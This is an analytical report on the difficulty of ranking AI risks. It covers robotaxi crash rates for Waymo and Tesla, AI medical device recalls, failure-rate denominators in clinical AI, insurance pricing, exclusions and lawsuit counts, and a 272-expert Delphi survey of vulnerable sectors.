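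The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions and checked the results against the form's record of where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, that record showed the automated vehicle hitting the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes the mismatch to the companies' wording, which the model followed even though it was instructed to rely on the point of contact.

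### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the car. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes. Tesla doesn't regularly publish its robotaxi mileage, but Electrek (2026) and Fortune (2026) both estimate that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by then, or one crash every 57,000 miles. They base this on different totals through November, about 500,000 miles for Electrek and 700,000 for Fortune.

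How bad the record looks depends on the human benchmark.

| Human benchmark | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| One minor collision per 229,000 miles (Tesla's own figure) | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| One crash per 200,000 miles, including an estimate of unreported ones | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Electrek gives both the first and the last of these benchmarks. The first also seems to use the wrong unit. Waymo explains that the 5.9 million crashes US police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. So although there is one crash per 540,000 miles of driving, the average vehicle is in a crash about every 300,000 miles. A company counts crashes involving its own vehicles, so 300,000 miles is the fairer comparison, and it makes Tesla's multiple 5.3.

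All of these multiples could be too high, because companies report minor contacts that most people wouldn't. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, roughly the same number as human drivers would have had over that distance in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied. Tesla's true share may be higher, since the company filed its reports after NHTSA raised the reporting threshold. But the 17 Tesla crashes that EVwire lists through March 2026 had an average speed of 5.9 mph, and in several the Tesla was standing still.

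Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids the human benchmark. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, or 7.4 per million miles, under the older rule that covered any contact. Tesla's 14 crashes come to 17.5 per million, with an interval from about 10 to 29. Tesla's rate was probably higher, even though the newer rule, which applied to Tesla, excludes more of the trivial contacts. The margin is uncertain because the mileage is an estimate, and Tesla's 14 may include crashes off public roads, which Teoh and colleagues removed from Waymo's total. Shrinking Tesla's rate toward an average for similar services would help with a record this short, but few services publish the rates needed to calculate that average.

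Supervision makes the comparison harder still. Electrek reports that a monitor was present in all 17 crashes. Monitors presumably prevented others, so the software might have done worse alone. But people also caused some of the crashes. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, remote operators were driving in at least two, and one of them drove a car over a curb into a metal fence. Those crashes should count in a ranking of services, because passengers are exposed to operators' mistakes as well as the software's, but not in a ranking of driving software.

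### Why disengagement counts misled

For years, California also made companies report disengagements, the times during testing when a person took over from the software or the software handed back control. Journalists often ranked companies by their miles per disengagement. Companies could count both the miles and the disengagements, but the rate depended on how cautious the supervising person was as well as how good the software was.

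Suppose two companies each test a self-driving car for 100,000 miles. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt. They do so 100 times, and the car would have crashed in only two of those cases. Company B's drivers wait until the last moment. They take over 10 times, and the car would have crashed in five of them. Company B's software is 2.5 times as likely to crash without a driver's intervention, even though its disengagement rate looks ten times better.

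A company could also improve its figure by testing on easier roads or by discouraging its drivers from stepping in, which would make testing more dangerous. Once it removed the driver, nobody in the car could take over, so the measure couldn't describe the service that the public uses. Crashes are rarer than disengagements but depend less on a supervisor's judgment. Teoh and colleagues count a crash as the system's even if a supervisor took over just before impact to try to avoid it.

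### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA clears nearly all AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), which doesn't require prospective testing on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so a single fault could account for several of the 182. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them.

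Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. The share of devices without any recall was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five, so about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year. Among devices not yet recalled, about 1.6% a year had a first recall over the next two years, and about 0.9% a year over the two after that. By this measure, inspectors should look at newly cleared devices first.

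Devices were more likely to be recalled if they had no reported clinical validation or came from a publicly traded company. After adjustment for the other feature, clearance date and medical specialty, the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from public companies (interval 2.4 to 14.6). Because recalls were rare, these odds ratios are close to the ratios of the chances of recall. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units.

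The validation result depends on the FDA's public summaries, and a company may have tested a device even if the summary doesn't mention it. The study also leaves out software updates that fixed a fault but weren't labeled as recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

Lee and colleagues fitted their model to past recalls but did not test it on later recalls. That test would be fairly easy because the list of devices is public.

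### Whether a recall shows failure or vigilance

A recall requires both a fault and someone who finds it and acts. Suppose 4% of public companies' devices have a serious fault and the companies find 90% of these faults, while 8% of private companies' devices have one and those companies find 20%. Public companies would recall 3.6% of their devices and private companies 1.6%, so the group with safer devices would have more than twice the recall rate.

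Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly, and call for further study. Greater vigilance or greater use could produce the same pattern. A fault that appears once in 10,000 scans will soon be found if 500 hospitals use the device, but may stay hidden for years if only two do. The FDA's list of devices does not show how many patients each one has served.

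Vigilance is a less likely explanation for the link between missing validation and recalls, since a company that skips clinical tests seems unlikely to be unusually careful afterwards. But differences in how widely devices are used could still explain part of the link. Among recalled devices, 78% of those from established public companies and 97% from smaller public companies lacked validation, compared with 40% from private companies. The model adjusts for the type of company but not for sales.

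An audit could distinguish between the explanations. If the FDA tested a random sample of devices that had never been recalled and found more faults in the private companies' products, their low recall rate would reflect poor detection. Without such an audit, a regulator that treats recalls as a mark against a company gives that company a reason to look less hard for faults.

Robotaxis have a milder version of this problem. Their sensors register contacts that a human driver might not notice, and in 41% of the single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Injuries and airbag deployments are a better basis for comparison because both people and companies are likely to notice them.

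### Choosing a denominator in clinical AI

To calculate a medical AI system's failure rate, a hospital has to decide what to divide the number of failures by. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) sets out three options: the number of outputs the system produces, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and the number of patient encounters in which it is active. The invented figures below show how much the choice changes the rate.

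| | Sepsis monitor | Scan reader | Dose adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful failures | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Outputs | 3,000,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Decisions | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures per 1,000 outputs | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| Failures per 1,000 decisions | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Failures per 1,000 encounters | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The scan reader has the highest failure rate per output, the sepsis monitor has the highest per decision, and the dose adviser has the highest per encounter. The ranking by output is the reverse of the ranking by decision.

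The sepsis monitor has a low failure rate per output because it recalculates each patient's risk hundreds of times, and clinicians never see most of the results. Its maker could halve that rate by recalculating twice as often, without helping any patient. Outputs are a reasonable unit for comparing two versions of the same monitor, but a poor one for comparing a monitor with a scan reader.

Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing records and the closest to what a patient cares about. But as Santoro notes, counting encounters gives the same weight to a visit in which AI played a trivial part as to one in which it drove the diagnosis. A hospital could lower its failure rate by using the system for patients who hardly need it.

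Decisions are the most useful unit for an inspector who wants to know how often clinicians go wrong with a system's advice. Most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI, although better logging could fix that. Even a complete log wouldn't show whether the AI caused the harm. If the sepsis monitor's patients are the sickest in the hospital, it may have the highest rate per decision and still save lives. Only a comparison with similar patients treated without it could show whether it does.

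### What most other uses lack

Researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rates because companies must report crashes, miles are easy to count, and police records of human drivers provide a comparison group. For medical devices, researchers have public recall records, a full list of products, and a comparison group of other devices cleared by the same route, but they have no count of how often the devices are used.

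Exposure is harder to measure in most other fields. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but employers don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI affects. For deepfakes, it isn't clear whether to count the files people generate, the viewers or the chances to commit fraud.

The IIHS research suggests that Waymo is the only self-driving car operator that has largely solved this problem, and only because it chose to publish its mileage. Santoro instead treats self-driving cars as the one field that has largely solved it. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report mileage by month, location and type of supervision. They also warn that researchers can't keep reading crash reports one by one as fleets grow.

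Even good rates from two fields can't be ranked directly when their units differ, as with Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and a first-year recall rate of 3.4% of devices. A regulator could instead compare each system with the people or methods it replaces to see where AI adds or reduces risk. Waymo's injury rate is 0.18 times that of human drivers, and a hospital could calculate the same kind of ratio for an AI scan reader by having radiologists read some scans without it.

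## Insurance prices, claims and lawsuits

An insurer that charges its riskiest customers too little loses money, so insurers have a strong reason to rank customers correctly by risk. They have ranked drivers, factories and hospitals for decades without forecasting when any of them would have an accident. They have very little claims history for AI, and the incidents and lawsuits on record point to different risks.

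### How an insurer ranks its customers

The insurer chooses an exposure unit, such as one car insured for a year or $100 of a factory's payroll. It sorts what it insures into classes, such as delivery vans and family cars. It then uses past claims to estimate each class's frequency (claims per exposure unit) and severity (average cost per claim). Multiplying the two gives the pure premium, the expected cost of claims per exposure unit.

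The invented figures below show the calculation for two classes of chatbot.

| | Shopping chatbots | Medical chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations on record | 2 billion | 200 million |
| Claims | 40 | 12 |
| Claims per million conversations | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Average claim | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Pure premium per million conversations | $1,000 | $6,000 |

A shop whose chatbot holds 30 million conversations a year would start with an expected cost of $30,000. Suppose the shop's own past claims cost 50% more than its class average, and its record is long enough to carry a weight of 20% under credibility theory. The insurer then adds 20% of 50%, or 10%, which brings the expected cost to $33,000. If expenses and profit make up 35% of each premium, the shop pays $33,000 / 0.65, or about $50,800.

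None of these steps requires predicting when a claim will come. The shop pays the same premium whether its next claim comes in March or November. If the insurer expects every claim to cost 10% more next year, it raises both pure premiums by 10%, and medical chatbots still cost six times as much per conversation to insure as shopping chatbots.

Slow lawsuits can distort the order, though. If shopping claims settle within months and medical claims take five years, a two-year record will make medical chatbots look cheaper to insure than they are. Actuaries usually correct for this using how long similar past claims took to settle, but few AI claims are old enough to provide that data.

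### The inputs missing for AI

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, identifies insurers' lack of information about their customers as the main obstacle. Insurers can't see which models a company runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist, so they can't measure exposure or sort companies into risk classes.

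They also can't prevent two problems. One is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. An insurer that charges the same price for agents that act alone and agents that must ask a person first will mostly attract companies whose agents act alone. The other is moral hazard, in which customers take less care once they have insurance.

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria known as the Berliner framework. CSIS draws on an assessment in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), published by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body. In that assessment, generative AI fails three of the criteria outright because insurers can't put a limit on the largest possible loss, can't estimate how often losses will occur, and know much less about the risk than their customers do.

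The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, argues that AI benchmarks score a model's capability on fixed tasks and were never designed for setting prices. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that reinsurers add a charge for uncertainty as a result. A high price for AI cover may therefore reflect how little the insurer knows about a use of AI rather than how dangerous that use is.

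### Incidents and lawsuits rank differently

In September 2026, the research organization RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson. They read insurers' filings with state regulators, AI incident databases, federal lawsuit records and state laws. The table shows the two main counts, as reported by Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

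| | AI Incident Database | Database of AI Litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI cases | 713 incidents | 249 lawsuits |
| Largest group | Misinformation and deepfakes | Intellectual property or improper training |
| Cases in that group | 599 (84%) | 150 (60%) |

If each case belongs to one group, at most 114 incidents (16%) can concern intellectual property or training, compared with 60% of lawsuits. That difference is too large to come from a few debatable labels.

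Neither share measures how common a problem is. RAND cautions that incidents are incompletely confirmed, and that a few contributors' interests affect which ones enter the database. Most of the lawsuits concern how developers built their models rather than anything a model did for a user. One example is the case over pirated books that Anthropic settled.

A company that only uses AI can learn little about its own risk from either collection. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, points out that such companies barely appear in the data, although insurance brokers mostly serve them. A broker who used the lawsuit ranking to advise a hospital would warn it first about training data, even if the hospital had never trained a model.

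RAND also identified six root causes across the incidents and lawsuits: model errors, security vulnerabilities, information and copyright violations, violations of civil and personal rights, fraud by malicious users, and misconduct by managers. Several of these can occur when the AI works exactly as its user intended, as when a fraudster makes a convincing deepfake. An inspector looking for unreliable systems would have to exclude such cases, but an insurer whose policy covers fraud has to pay for them.

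### From harm to insured loss

A harm leads to a successful lawsuit only if the victim can identify someone to sue, prove that person or company responsible, and recover enough money to justify the cost. It leads to an insured loss only if somebody also has a policy that covers it. Different harms fail to meet different conditions, as in this invented example.

| | Deepfakes of private individuals | Training on copyrighted work | Wrong advice from company chatbots |
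|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who win compensation | 0.1% | 10% | 2% |
| Successful claims | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Share of claims that insurance covers | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Insured claims | 2 | 10 | 32 |

Deepfakes rank first by number of victims, copyright by successful claims, and wrong advice by insured claims. All three rankings are correct, but a regulator trying to protect the most people would want the ranking by victims, while an insurer would want the one by insured claims.

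Deepfake victims often have nobody to sue, because the person who made the fake is anonymous, abroad or poor. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that malicious use was common among the incidents it analyzed, and that most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system. These victims usually have no contract with the developer either.

Copyright owners are in a stronger position because they know what they own, the defendants are wealthy companies, and US law allows courts to award damages for each registered work without proof of financial loss. A patient harmed by an AI system's advice may have suffered far more but find it harder to win a lawsuit. In an abstract reproduced by LexBlog, the law professor Mark Geistfeld notes that many scholars of injury law think AI is too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect in most cases.

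Contracts also affect who bears the loss. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports Gallagher Re's view that courts generally hold the company using an AI tool responsible for its output, while the vendor typically limits its own liability to 12 months of fees. A retailer that pays $20,000 a year for a chatbot could recover at most $20,000 from the vendor, even if the chatbot's mistakes cost the retailer $1 million. Mistakes by vendors' models could therefore cause larger losses for retailers than for the vendors.

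Insurers can pay for a loss without a lawsuit. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when a deepfake video call deceived an employee in Hong Kong. A company can insure itself directly against that kind of theft, so deepfakes may rank higher in insurers' payments than in court records.

### How fast lawsuits are growing

Gallagher Re counts many more lawsuits than RAND does. Risk & Insurance reports that US lawsuits related to generative AI totaled more than 700 between 2020 and 2025, and that the total grew 978% from 2021 to 2025. New filings rose 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. If companies' use of generative AI grew about as fast, the number of lawsuits per use hardly changed.

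The two counts also differ in the share of lawsuits about intellectual property. Patent cases are 11.9% of Gallagher Re's total and copyright cases 11.2%, about 23% together, compared with 60% in RAND's. But 23% of Gallagher Re's 700 lawsuits is about 160, close to RAND's 150, so the two collections seem to contain a similar number of intellectual property cases. Gallagher Re's also has perhaps 540 other cases, compared with 99 in RAND's.

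Gallagher Re's definition is probably broader. CSIS describes the 978% as growth in the cumulative total, which implies about 65 lawsuits by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Under a broad definition, intellectual property is one large category among several. Personal injury claims, which Gallagher Re uses to mean those involving privacy violations and misuse of personal data, account for 10.2%, almost the same share as copyright.

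One large settlement can determine which category of lawsuit costs the most. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in the pirated books case. If that case were one of 700 lawsuits and the other 699 cost an average of $1 million each, it would account for about two thirds of the total cost, and copyright would rank first whatever the other cases were about.

The growth figures for lawsuits come from *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* (Hill and Pocock), a report Gallagher Re wrote in association with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Testudo, a company that launched insurance against generative AI lawsuits in January 2026. Testudo benefits if companies think lawsuits are multiplying, and a broad definition makes the count larger. The CSIS paper relies on Testudo's data for the same figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them. RAND doesn't sell insurance, which is one reason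 to give its narrower count more weight, although a narrow definition can also miss relevant cases.

### A leading worry but a small source of claims

The insurer Allianz asks businesses and insurance professionals each year which risks concern them most. In its 2026 survey, AI came second, up from tenth the year before. According to Insurance Business' *AI vaults to second-biggest business threat in Allianz Risk Barometer*, 42% of respondents chose cyber incidents, 32% AI and 29% business interruption. But in November 2026, Allianz Commercial's *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* said that AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data.

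Allianz attributes much of the gap to record-keeping. Insurers may record a loss involving AI under cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI claims, and that employees often use AI tools without approval or documentation, which makes the tools' role in a loss hard to trace.

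The Allianz report sorts these losses into four types:

- In a direct loss, the AI causes the harm. A truck crash victim, for example, alleged that a driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot.
- In an AI-related loss, AI is a major factor but the harm comes from management, legal or similar problems. The main example is "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do and investors sue.
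- In an AI-accelerated loss, criminals use AI to make fraud or cyberattacks more effective.
- In an AI-dependency loss, something else goes wrong and reliance on AI makes it worse. When an outage hit one retailer's supply chain platform, its warehouses had to use paper, which led to picking errors and delays.

AI's role is much easier to identify in some types of claim than in others. Investors who sue over AI washing mention AI in their complaint, but the victim of a phishing email may never learn whether a model wrote it. A ranking of confirmed AI claims would therefore put managers' liability too high and cybercrime too low. Allianz is developing a way to classify claims by cause across all its types of insurance, which could reduce this bias.

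An AI-related legal claim is not always evidence that an AI system failed. Investors can sue a company for exaggerating what a system can do, even if it works well, or for advertising one that doesn't exist. Investors filed 7 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. These lawsuits mostly concern what managers told investors, so a software company could rank high in a count of them even if its products were reliable.

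A simpler explanation for the gap is that AI losses are still small, and some figures support it. Hinton cites an FBI estimate that AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025. By comparison, Allianz Commercial analyzed five years of business interruption claims worth almost €7 billion, or about €1.4 billion a year. One familiar type of claim therefore cost more per year than all the AI-related cybercrime the FBI counted, although the FBI probably missed cases in which victims didn't recognize AI.

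Cyber claims in early 2025 don't suggest a large hidden increase either. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) reported that large claims fell 30% in number and 50% in severity in the first half of 2025. Allianz credited better detection and response at larger companies. AI may have made attacks worse, but if so, better defenses more than offset the effect and insured losses still fell.

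In *AI Risk*, Allianz accepts part of the simpler explanation, describing confirmed losses as limited and saying it expects claims to lag behind adoption. The two explanations are compatible, and the available figures don't show how much each contributes. An insurer could find out by having investigators check a random sample of closed cyber, crime and liability claims for AI involvement. If they found it in 1% of claims, hidden AI losses would probably be minor, while finding it in 20% would support Allianz's argument.

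The survey is weak evidence of hidden losses. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* surveyed 3,338 people from 97 countries, including Allianz's customers, brokers and staff, in October and November 2025, a year before the claims report. The jump from tenth to second in one year may reflect new AI products and news coverage more than new losses. Allianz also sells insurance and advice on managing risk, so it gains if businesses believe the visible claims are only a small part of the problem.

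People's jobs seem to affect which AI risks they rank first. Allianz and The D&O Diary, a blog about managers' liability, surveyed 250 professionals in that field, and 28% put AI washing first, tied with data privacy. In a Gallagher survey of 1,250 companies, the top risks were AI errors and misinformation (57%), legal and reputational risks (56%) and data protection (55%), though those shares are too close to rank with confidence.

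### Exclusions and silent policies

RAND sorts insurers into three groups. Some exclude AI losses, others explicitly cover them, and the largest group has policies that don't mention AI. A customer with one of these policies may be covered, but might have to go to court to find out.

AI exclusions are spreading. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use ISO's forms, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance providers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests.

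A list of exclusions doesn't rank AI uses by danger. The insurer Berkley filed an exclusion that covers every aspect of AI, including development, use, staff training and statements to investors. It would apply to a meeting scheduler as well as to a system that recommends drug doses, so it doesn't show which Berkley considers riskier.

Exclusions will also make claims records harder to interpret. Suppose hospitals and shops each have 100 AI losses a year, all insured. If insurers then exclude AI from half the hospitals' policies, next year's claims might show 50 losses at hospitals and 100 at shops, even though hospitals are no safer. Dividing claims by the number of policies that still cover AI would correct the error, but that requires the adoption figures RAND couldn't find. If insurers exclude the most dangerous uses first, those uses will show the fewest claims.

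Experts disagree about how much cover remains. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that several existing types of insurance already cover AI liability without naming it, and that fears of an uninsurable technology will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Kenneally (2026), in *Artificial Insurance*, concludes that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave significant AI harms uncovered. Testudo's chief executive told S&P Global that insurers are already paying AI claims under policies that don't mention AI. This supports Abraham and Sharkey's view that some cover exists, but Testudo has an interest in making those insurers worry about their exposure.

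### Tests and audits instead of loss history

A few insurers sell cover designed for AI and examine the system or its owner instead of past claims. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Armilla requires ongoing assessments of a model's quality. Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI.

A test can work well when the policy covers what the test measures. Suppose a mortgage tool gets 60 of 2,000 test applications wrong (3%), and the policy pays if the error rate exceeds 5% over the next 10,000 applications. If those applications resemble the test, the chance of a payout is well below one in 1,000. Almost all the risk comes from changes, such as a recession that brings in different borrowers or an update to the model. The insurer must still estimate that risk by judgment, though repeated assessments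 can detect a change sooner.

Tests are less useful for predicting lawsuits. A lending tool's error rate doesn't show how many rejected applicants will sue, or whether a court will find that the lender discriminated. Answers about governance are even less directly related to losses, because a company's staff can ignore an excellent written policy.

Insurers could check whether customers with poor audit scores later have more claims per unit of exposure, but the specialist products are too new to test this well. Armilla's launched in 2025 and Testudo's in 2026.

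Outsiders would struggle to run the test themselves. Insurers licensed by a US state generally file their policy wording and rates with its regulator, and RAND found no standalone AI policies in those filings. Specialist insurers that sell outside that system may already charge some sectors more than others, but their prices don't appear in the public filings. CSIS puts the limits on these policies at no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer, so researchers would learn little about disasters even from a complete record of claims.

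Sellers of this cover helped write some of the industry's evidence that customers need it. For example, the broker Lockton Re published a report on gaps in AI coverage with Armilla (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*). The gaps may be real, since anyone can check a policy's exclusions, but the reports are less reliable on how often companies will suffer losses that policies exclude.

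### When one model causes many losses

Insurance works because most customers don't have a loss in the same year. A fault in a widely used AI model could break that pattern. The broker Gallagher Re warns that such a fault could cause losses across industries and countries at once, whereas an ordinary catastrophe has geographic limits (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

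When customers rely on the same AI model, the effect on insurance prices can be very large. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. Their losses might be independent, or they might all use the same model and lose money only when it fails. In either case, the insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and investors want an 8% return on that capital.

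| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss the insurer must be able to pay | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital beyond the expected loss | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.7 million | $79 million |
| Price per customer before expenses | $10,700 | $89,200 |

Customers in the second case don't fail more often or lose more on average, but they pay more than eight times as much. If law firms all relied on one model and hospitals used many, law firms could pay much higher premiums than hospitals even if both had the same expected loss. A regulator who used premiums to rank failure rates would then wrongly prioritize law firms for inspection.

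Sorting customers only by sector also leads the insurer to underestimate the risk of many claims in the same year. Even if it limits its business in each sector, hospitals, law firms and shops may all have a bad year together if they use the same model. The insurer would need to classify customers by underlying model as well, but many companies buy AI inside other software and may not know which model it uses.

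RAND describes other ways for losses to accumulate. An attacker could exploit the same weakness in many AI systems. A court ruling could make a common practice unlawful, so that hundreds of companies face claims for what they did years earlier. The technology doesn't have to fail for that to happen, and companies that use different models could all be liable.

Estimates of the worst case are speculative. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites an estimate of about $100 billion in direct damage from an AI catastrophe, made by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another seller of AI cover. CSIS compares the problem to terrorism and pandemics, whose risks private insurers also struggle to spread, and wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop.

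### The precedent of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers began with similar problems. They lacked reliable loss data, threats changed quickly, and assessing a customer could require intrusive access to its systems, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Cover became easier to buy as incidents and data accumulated. CSIS estimates that the market took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a dependable way to verify customers' security. Abraham and Sharkey expect AI insurance to follow a similar path, and put US cyber insurance at $16.6 billion.

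Cyber risk has also worried businesses more than its place in the claims data would suggest, coming first in Allianz's survey every year since 2022. Allianz's *Fire, natural catastrophes and faulty workmanship top causes of insurance claims* reports that the company handled fewer than 100 cyber claims in 2016 and more than 1,000 in both 2020 and 2021, yet cyber was still outside the top ten causes of loss. AI's low position in today's claims therefore doesn't rule out a large increase later, but it doesn't make one likely either.

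Allianz notes that part of the growth in cyber claims came from selling more cyber insurance. As specialist AI cover spreads, AI claims will probably rise for the same reason, so insurers will need to compare claims per policy rather than total claims.

Rankings of cyber losses by cause are hard to compare over time. Allianz Commercial reported in *New data privacy trends help drive growth in frequency and severity* (2024) that two thirds of large cyber losses in the first half of 2024 involved a data or privacy breach. A year later, it named ransomware as the biggest cause, with 60% of the value of large claims. Criminals who demand a ransom often steal data too, so one attack can belong to both groups, and the main cause may not have changed.

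Allianz groups cyber claims by cause, so its figures can't show which sectors kept their rankings over time. Checking this would require claims per insured company in each sector, from the same insurers and under similar policies, for an early year such as 2016 and a later one. These data would still cover only insured companies. Allianz reports a widening gap between insured and uninsured companies, so a sector where few companies buy insurance could look safer than it is.

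Cyber rankings may also be a better guide to deliberate attacks using AI than to accidental AI failures. When large companies improve their defenses, criminals can move to smaller companies or another sector, which changes the order of risk. Deepfake fraudsters can do the same. A dosing system's mistakes don't move to another sector when hospitals add a safeguard, so a ranking of accidental failures could stay accurate longer than a ranking of attacks.

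## Expert surveys of sectors and risks

Insurers have few AI claims to learn from, and no one has data on disasters that haven't happened, so researchers can ask experts instead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about which risks would do the most harm by 2030 and which sectors were most vulnerable.

### How the survey worked

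The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three.

To take part, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, found through their own database and other experts' nominations, and 163 took part. The other 109 or so participants came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. About 45% of all participants worked at universities and only 4% at leading AI companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other experts are.

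The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, experts estimated how severe the harm would be and scored how vulnerable 14 sectors were on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

This makes comparisons between sectors more reliable than comparisons between risks. The same panel scored every sector for a given risk, but the panels for two risks could have mostly different members. If specialists in cyberattacks are more pessimistic than specialists in misinformation, cyberattacks will rank higher even if the two risks are equally dangerous.

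Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds. Any changes would be hard to interpret. Experts saw charts of one another's ratings, the written comments, and summaries of those comments, at least some of which were generated by AI. Seeing this material could have pulled everyone in the same direction. The survey also pre-filled each expert's previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

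The experts still disagreed widely at the end. When all of them chose their top three concerns from the full list, only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by these votes but 20th by severity.

### The most vulnerable sectors

Across most risks, the experts judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. Information includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing, and national security means the armed forces. The experts associated the information sector with disinformation and loss of privacy, finance with fraud and security flaws, and national security with weapons and cyberattacks.

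Health care had a median score of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Hotels and restaurants, arts and entertainment, and a combined sector of farming, mining, construction and manufacturing mostly had medians of 2 or 3.

The order within the top three is not firm, so it is safer to treat them as a group. The paper lists information first and national security third, while the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) swaps the two. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* puts national security second.

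The study's test for consensus doesn't establish the order of the sectors either. It requires at least 90% of experts to be within one point of the median, and most to choose the median. Suppose 70% of experts give both finance and health care a 4, while the other 30% give finance a 5 and health care a 3. Both sectors would have a median of 4 and pass the test, but finance would average 4.3 and health care 3.7.

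Experts agreed most about which sectors were the most and least vulnerable, and less about those in between, much as in the league tables of clinics and schools. A regulator can use the results to distinguish the information sector from the hotel sector, but not to rank the sectors in the middle.

The overall ranking also depends on how the researchers divided up the risks, because it averages each sector's scores across them. Suppose information scores 5 on two risks about false content and 3 on eight others, while finance scores 3.5 on all ten. Finance then has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.4. If the researchers split each content risk into two, information's average rises to 3.67 and overtakes finance's, without any change in anyone's view of either sector. The actual list has separate entries for false information, loss of consensus reality, and disinformation, all of which strongly affect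 the information sector.

### Vulnerability and failure rate

A sector can be vulnerable without having a high failure rate. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defined vulnerability by how much people and operations interact with or depend on AI and how badly they would be hurt if the hazard occurred. These roughly correspond to exposure and severity. The experts didn't estimate how often AI fails per use, the remaining factor in expected loss.

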